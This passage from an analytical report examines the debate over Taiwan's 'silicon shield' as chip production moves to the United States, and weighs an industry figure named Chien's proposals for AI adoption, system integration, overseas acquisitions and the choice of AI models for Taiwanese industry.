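People who fear relocation base their argument on American interests. Yin Chi-ming (尹啟銘), a former economics minister, asked in March 2025 what Washington had promised in return for TSMC's extra US$100 billion. In an interview reported by 鉅亨網, he said it had guaranteed neither Taiwan's security for the next four years nor freedom from a 100% chip tariff, and he worried that the silicon shield would soon be gone. Homare Endo, an emeritus professor at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, took the argument further in 三立新聞網's *台積電赴美投資6年增22倍*, an article from early December 2026. A Washington think tank had proposed that US forces fall back to islands farther from China and stay out of a conflict over Taiwan. Endo linked this proposal to Trump's chip policy, arguing that the less America depends on Taiwan's chips, the more abandoning the island would suit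 American interests.

Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, denies that the United States is hollowing out Taiwan's industry. At the forum where Feith spoke, he called the claim a flawed political weapon and said the industry was enjoying its best years ever. He said anyone who believed otherwise had not recently visited Hsinchu or Tainan, where many of the chip factories are. Taiwan's recent growth supports his view, but Yin and Endo are worried about what will happen once the American factories are running, which current growth cannot show.

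Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thinks Taiwan may hold "the strongest card in the world". He told 中央社 in October 2026 that most countries cannot build their own advanced AI models and have to bargain with the United States or China for access. Taiwan could use its chips to ask for early access to the best American models or priority access to computing power. He argued that new factories take years to reach full output, so existing ones will stay important at least in the short term. After that, Taiwan could point to the size of its American investments and its cooperation on export controls.

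That second source of leverage seems weaker, because Taiwan can bargain with a factory it has yet to build but cannot move it back once it is built. Taiwan's dominance in chips can also count against it. The Lowy Institute warned that this dominance could bring higher tariffs under Trump, and pointed to his reported proposal that the US government invest in Intel as a sign that Washington did not want to rely on TSMC alone.

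Mehta and Miller are mainly describing commercial leverage, meaning what Taiwan can get from customers and governments because they need its products. Military deterrence depends on whether Beijing expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking. Chen, the former TSMC vice-president, doubts that chips have much effect on that judgment. He advised Taiwanese not to use the term "silicon shield", and quoted Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, as saying that China would neither attack Taiwan because of semiconductors nor hold back because of them. Feith expects America to depend on Taiwan's hardware for many years, but he warned that the island was spending too little on its defence. Experts quoted by 三立新聞網 in July 2026 were more confident and thought the shield would last until at least 2030.

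Chien's argument is about commercial leverage. No public statement by him has turned up on whether chips deter an attack or whether the United States would defend Taiwan. His idea of keeping the brain at home also has military implications, although he did not mention them. If American factories could not run for long without engineers in Taiwan, Washington would still have a reason to protect the island after production moved. But it would also have a reason to demand that the engineers and research move too.

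## What does Chien want Taiwan to become?

Chien wants Taiwan to use the income from its hardware boom to adopt AI in every industry, sell complete systems and buy businesses abroad. He has proposed these ideas one at a time since 2024, so the links between them are partly this report's reconstruction. Selling complete systems fits Taiwan's strengths best and is the smallest change from what the island does now. Adopting AI in every industry would change Taiwan more, but it depends on models that come mostly from American or Chinese companies.

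### Is data the oil?

According to the Taipei Times, Chien told the Taipei forum in March 2024 that "the real oil is data, and semiconductors are just a conduit," rejecting the popular idea that chips are the new oil. If he is right, the companies that own the data should end up richer than those that make the chips. He pointed out that Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which he counted as data companies, were among the ten most valuable companies in the world.

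That list supports him less than it seems to, because Apple earns most of its money from devices and the same news report also ranked TSMC in the top ten.

The pipe makers have also prospered since then. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC breaks into Fortune Global 500 top 100 for first time* (2026) lists TSMC's revenue as US$122.26 billion in the 2026 ranking of the world's largest companies. Wistron, a Taiwanese maker of AI servers, had US$70.18 billion in revenue and climbed 298 places, more than any other company on the list. In July TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to more than 40%, 數位時代 reported.

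Chien's comparison leaves out scarcity. The supplier of whatever is hardest to get can usually charge the most, and since 2024 that has often been computing power. Unlike data, which can be copied at almost no cost, every chip has to be manufactured. His claim could still come true if the supply of chips catches up with demand.

TSMC itself is investing to increase that supply. It planned capital spending of US$60–64 billion for 2026, with 70 to 80% going to its advanced processes. If its revenue grew 40% from the Fortune figure, it would reach about US$171 billion, and more than a third of that would go into buildings and equipment. This need for repeated investment is a better argument for Chien's programme than the oil comparison. Taiwan has to keep investing with each generation of chips to hold its lead in hardware, and if a buyer paused its orders, Taiwan could be left with expensive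 factories and too little work for them.

### An ageing island with money to spend

Chien's case for services starts from Taiwan's low birth rate. In the spring 2025 interview summarised by 紀 and 張, he argued that in countries with few children, everyone moves into high-end services rather than manufacturing. He saw the tariff dispute as Taiwan's chance to do the same.

This is too strong as a description of other countries. South Korea has one of the world's lowest birth rates and still exports chips, cars and ships on a huge scale. A shortage of workers is a good reason to leave industries that need many people for each dollar they earn. That description fits simple assembly much better than a modern chip factory, where machines do most of the work.

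Chien has since been more cautious about software. At Meet Taipei in November 2026, he said that one-person companies suit only Silicon Valley, where founders can easily hire specialised help and sell to a world market. 數位時代 reported that, of 100 start-ups selected that year by the Californian investor Y Combinator, 19 consisted of one person with a set of AI tools. Chien argued that the hardware on which Taiwan's global business relies takes a team. This fits his earlier position if Taiwanese software is sold worldwide as part of Taiwanese machines, but that is a narrower ambition than a general move into software services.

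Taiwanese companies could also buy the software businesses they lack. In 2025, Chien thought TSMC's fame would make foreign acquisitions easier, because its American investment had shown that Taiwan had both technology and money. At the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research forum on 21 July 2026, he said Taiwan was changing from an "island of engineers" into an "island of international capital" and now had to learn to use its capital to create more value (陳, 2026, *台經院 50 週年高峰論壇智庫、政府、產業攜手擘劃台灣下一個50經濟藍圖*). He said AI agents, robots and the worldwide network of Taiwanese businesses would make up for the shrinking workforce, and remote management would extend the island's economic reach.

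陳's report opens with the same text as 中央社訊息平台's *台經院50週年論壇 智庫、政府、產業攜手擘劃台灣未來經濟藍圖* (2026), a release from the institute that held the forum, so some of the wording may be the organiser's. But the phrase "island of international capital" also appears in the account of Chien's university talk a month earlier, so the idea is probably his.

Taiwanese companies have the money for acquisitions, at least on paper. Taiwan's stock market passed US$5 trillion in total value in May 2026, according to TWSE (2026), the company that runs the exchange. High share prices help with acquisitions because a company can pay with its own shares. If its share price doubles and the target's price stays the same, it needs only half as many shares to buy the target.

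The AI boom raised the share prices, so this advantage disappears if the boom ends. It also belongs mainly to hardware companies, which may prefer to buy more hardware. TSMC's fame might get a smaller Taiwanese company a meeting with a foreign seller, but it won't help the buyer keep the programmers after the sale. The rivalry between the United States and China could make some deals easier, because a government that would block a Chinese buyer has less reason to refuse a Taiwanese one. A Taiwanese buyer with large factories in China might still face questions.

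### Putting AI to work in existing industries

Chien's main idea in 2026 is 產業AI化, or industry adoption of AI. At China Medical University on 25 June he contrasted it with the "AI industry", the companies that build large models. He expected the fastest growth to come from using AI throughout existing industries, including their research, according to the release that 中央社 carried.

His most detailed example was the hospital. He picked healthcare because it combines highly paid professionals with huge stores of data. AI would first take over paperwork and medical records. Virtual case managers would then track patients and their medication around the clock, and finally AI-controlled robots would do some of the physical care.

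Chien thought it almost impossible to test such changes on a large scale inside a working hospital. He advised leading institutions to build a separate virtual hospital within five years. It would run entirely on data, with real patients making up only about 1%, and medical experts rather than programmers would lead it. He also expected simulation to cut drug development from ten years to five or fewer.

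A virtual hospital could be a safe place to try out record-keeping, scheduling and the handling of warnings. It would be much less useful for testing whether a treatment works, because simulated patients respond only as their designers expect. The same problem limits his forecast for drugs. Simulation can shorten the search for a promising compound, but the trials that follow need real people and enough time for side effects to appear.

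Chien's evidence that Taiwan was behind in using AI is also weak. In 2024 he cited a 2023 survey in which Americans made up about 11% of ChatGPT's users, followed by users in India, Japan, Indonesia and the Philippines. Few users were Taiwanese. But each of those countries has more than 100 million people, while Taiwan has about 23 million. If Taiwanese people had used ChatGPT as often as Americans, they would have made up about 0.7% of its users, so the survey cannot show that Taiwan lagged. Taiwan's low diffusion score in the Bloomberg ranking he cited is better evidence, but it dates from the same period.

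Chien blamed a "knowledge gap", since the tools were available but people were not using them. In July 2026, at the forum where Chien spoke, President Lai Ching-te promised resources to help small businesses adopt AI, and the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, announced an extra NT$110 billion to help small and medium-sized companies upgrade. The funding shows that the government still saw a weakness, but not how many companies use AI, and "upgrading" can also mean buying a new machine tool.

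A stronger reason to spread AI beyond the chip industry is that it could help raise wages elsewhere. Taiwan's economy grew 14.55% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely because of semiconductors and AI servers, according to *數位關鍵字248.人均GDP破四萬為何薪水沒跟上？* (2026), a 數位時代 podcast episode about why wages had not kept up with output. If AI made workers in hospitals, shops and older factories more productive, they would have a better case for higher pay. They could also lose their jobs. According to the university's account of Chien's talk, the American bank Morgan Stanley was already using AI to shrink its teams of analysts.

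### From assembling servers to designing systems

Chien told the July forum that some Taiwanese companies had moved beyond pure manufacturing and become system integrators. He expected this to bring higher gross margins, more service work and a larger network of suppliers, according to TechNews.

A contract assembler builds what its customer has designed, while a system integrator is responsible for making the whole installation work. The integrator designs how the racks, power, cooling and networking fit together, tests them and may maintain them afterwards. Customers can't easily compare an integrator's price with another company's, and changing supplier halfway through would be risky, so the integrator can charge more.

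The first results are mixed. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec, Compal and Pegatron all had higher revenue in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, according to DIGITIMES's *台系ODM/EMS 2Q26*. But their gross and operating margins moved in different directions. DIGITIMES attributed this to differences in products and costs, and in how the companies buy components and record revenue.

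The last of these makes margins a poor test of Chien's claim. Suppose a server maker charges $100 for work and parts that cost it $80, a gross margin of 20%. If it also buys $300 worth of AI chips and passes them on at cost, its revenue rises to $400 but its profit stays at $20, so its margin falls to 5%. Its skill and bargaining power haven't changed. Profit per server would be a fairer measure, and a company could do well on it while its margin fell.

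The largest companies may gain more from their size than from the new label. AI servers are becoming harder to design, and their makers are spending more on factories and staff. DIGITIMES reported in August 2026 that several suppliers expected orders to concentrate in fewer companies, which could then negotiate better terms. Suppliers have an interest in saying this, but the reasoning is sound, because a customer with three possible suppliers has less choice than one with ten. But the customers are also few and large, and Nvidia designs much of its own server racks, so integrators will have to share the extra profit.

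Other speakers at the July forum supported Chien's general direction. AUO's chairman, 彭双浪, said the display maker had already moved from selling panels to selling complete "smart" systems. Quanta's chief technology officer, 張嘉淵, warned that success in hardware could trap Taiwan in old ways of thinking. Both executives were describing their own companies' strategies, and Chien, as an ASUS director, has a similar interest.

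Selling systems would make Taiwan harder to replace but not much less dependent on AI spending, because an integrator, like an assembler, loses orders when American companies stop building data centres.

### Whose AI models would Taiwan use?

A hospital or factory that adopts AI can pay for access to an American model over the internet, download an open model, which may well be Chinese, or use one built in Taiwan. Published accounts of Chien's talks in June and July 2026 don't record him choosing among these options. He said that growth would not come only from building large models, but that is not an argument against Taiwan having its own.

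He came closest to the question when he discussed patients' privacy. He suggested that hospitals could divide the work between outside cloud services and their own computers, convert the data into vectors (lists of numbers that a computer can search by meaning), or build their own server rooms. A hospital that runs everything in its own server room will usually need an open model, because companies rarely let customers have a copy of the leading closed models.

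The risk of depending on American models became visible that same month. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). Chien gave his university talk while the models were unavailable, though the university's account does not mention the episode. An interruption of under three weeks would be a nuisance for an office that uses AI to write reports, but it could be dangerous for a hospital whose virtual case managers check patients' medication, unless the hospital had a second model ready.

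Open models from China avoid that danger, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever a government later decides. In July 2026, a TechNews article on the views of Sega Cheng (程世嘉), co-founder and chairman of the Taiwanese AI company iKala, reported that these models had nearly caught up with the closed models led by American companies. The article calls open models a new "Belt and Road", after China's programme of financing roads, ports and railways abroad. The comparison implies that a free model can also create influence, since companies that build products around it may come to depend on its maker for improvements. Cheng saw the competition as one between states, which makes the choice of a model more than a technical matter.

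Chien joined iKala's board in 2020, according to the financial data site Zonebourse, and had probably left it by January 2026. The seat gave him a business tie to Cheng. That doesn't show that he shares Cheng's view of Chinese models, but any agreement between them would not be fully independent.

Using Chinese models would also fit poorly with Chien's 2025 advice that Taiwanese companies win customers who were dropping Chinese suppliers. A company that sells a server or medical device as free of Chinese parts would weaken its case if the product used a Chinese model, even one it had downloaded and checked.

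President Lai responded at the July forum by promising "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run and control for itself, and more national computing power. A Taiwanese model could be useful without matching the best American one. It could handle sensitive records and serve as a backup, while companies used foreign models for harder work. This would fit Chien's emphasis on adoption, but Taiwan would have to keep paying to update a model that might have few users outside the island.

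The historian Chris Miller gave Taiwan advice similar to Chien's in November 2025. He said it should compete "in the software and application layers as well" as in chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan needs to compete in whole value chain not only in chips*. He did not expect any country to become self-sufficient, and he thought geopolitics mattered less to a supplier whose technology everyone else needed. That last point implies a stricter standard for software than Chien's. Software that foreign hospitals relied on would give Washington or Beijing a new reason to need Taiwan, whereas an AI system that makes a Taiwanese hospital more efficient helps only Taiwan's economy.

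The Lowy Institute applies the same reasoning to security, arguing that Taiwan should add an "AI shield" to the protection its chips provide. Taiwan would become indispensable in AI infrastructure, innovation and governance, so that an attack would do the world even more harm. Of Chien's proposals, system integration comes closest to this, because foreign data centres would depend on Taiwanese companies for design and maintenance as well as parts. The institute also wants Taiwan to find more partners, and Chien similarly hopes to sell Taiwan-made products around the world. But most large buyers of AI servers are American, so his programme would probably tie Taiwan more closely to the United States before it brought in many customers elsewhere.
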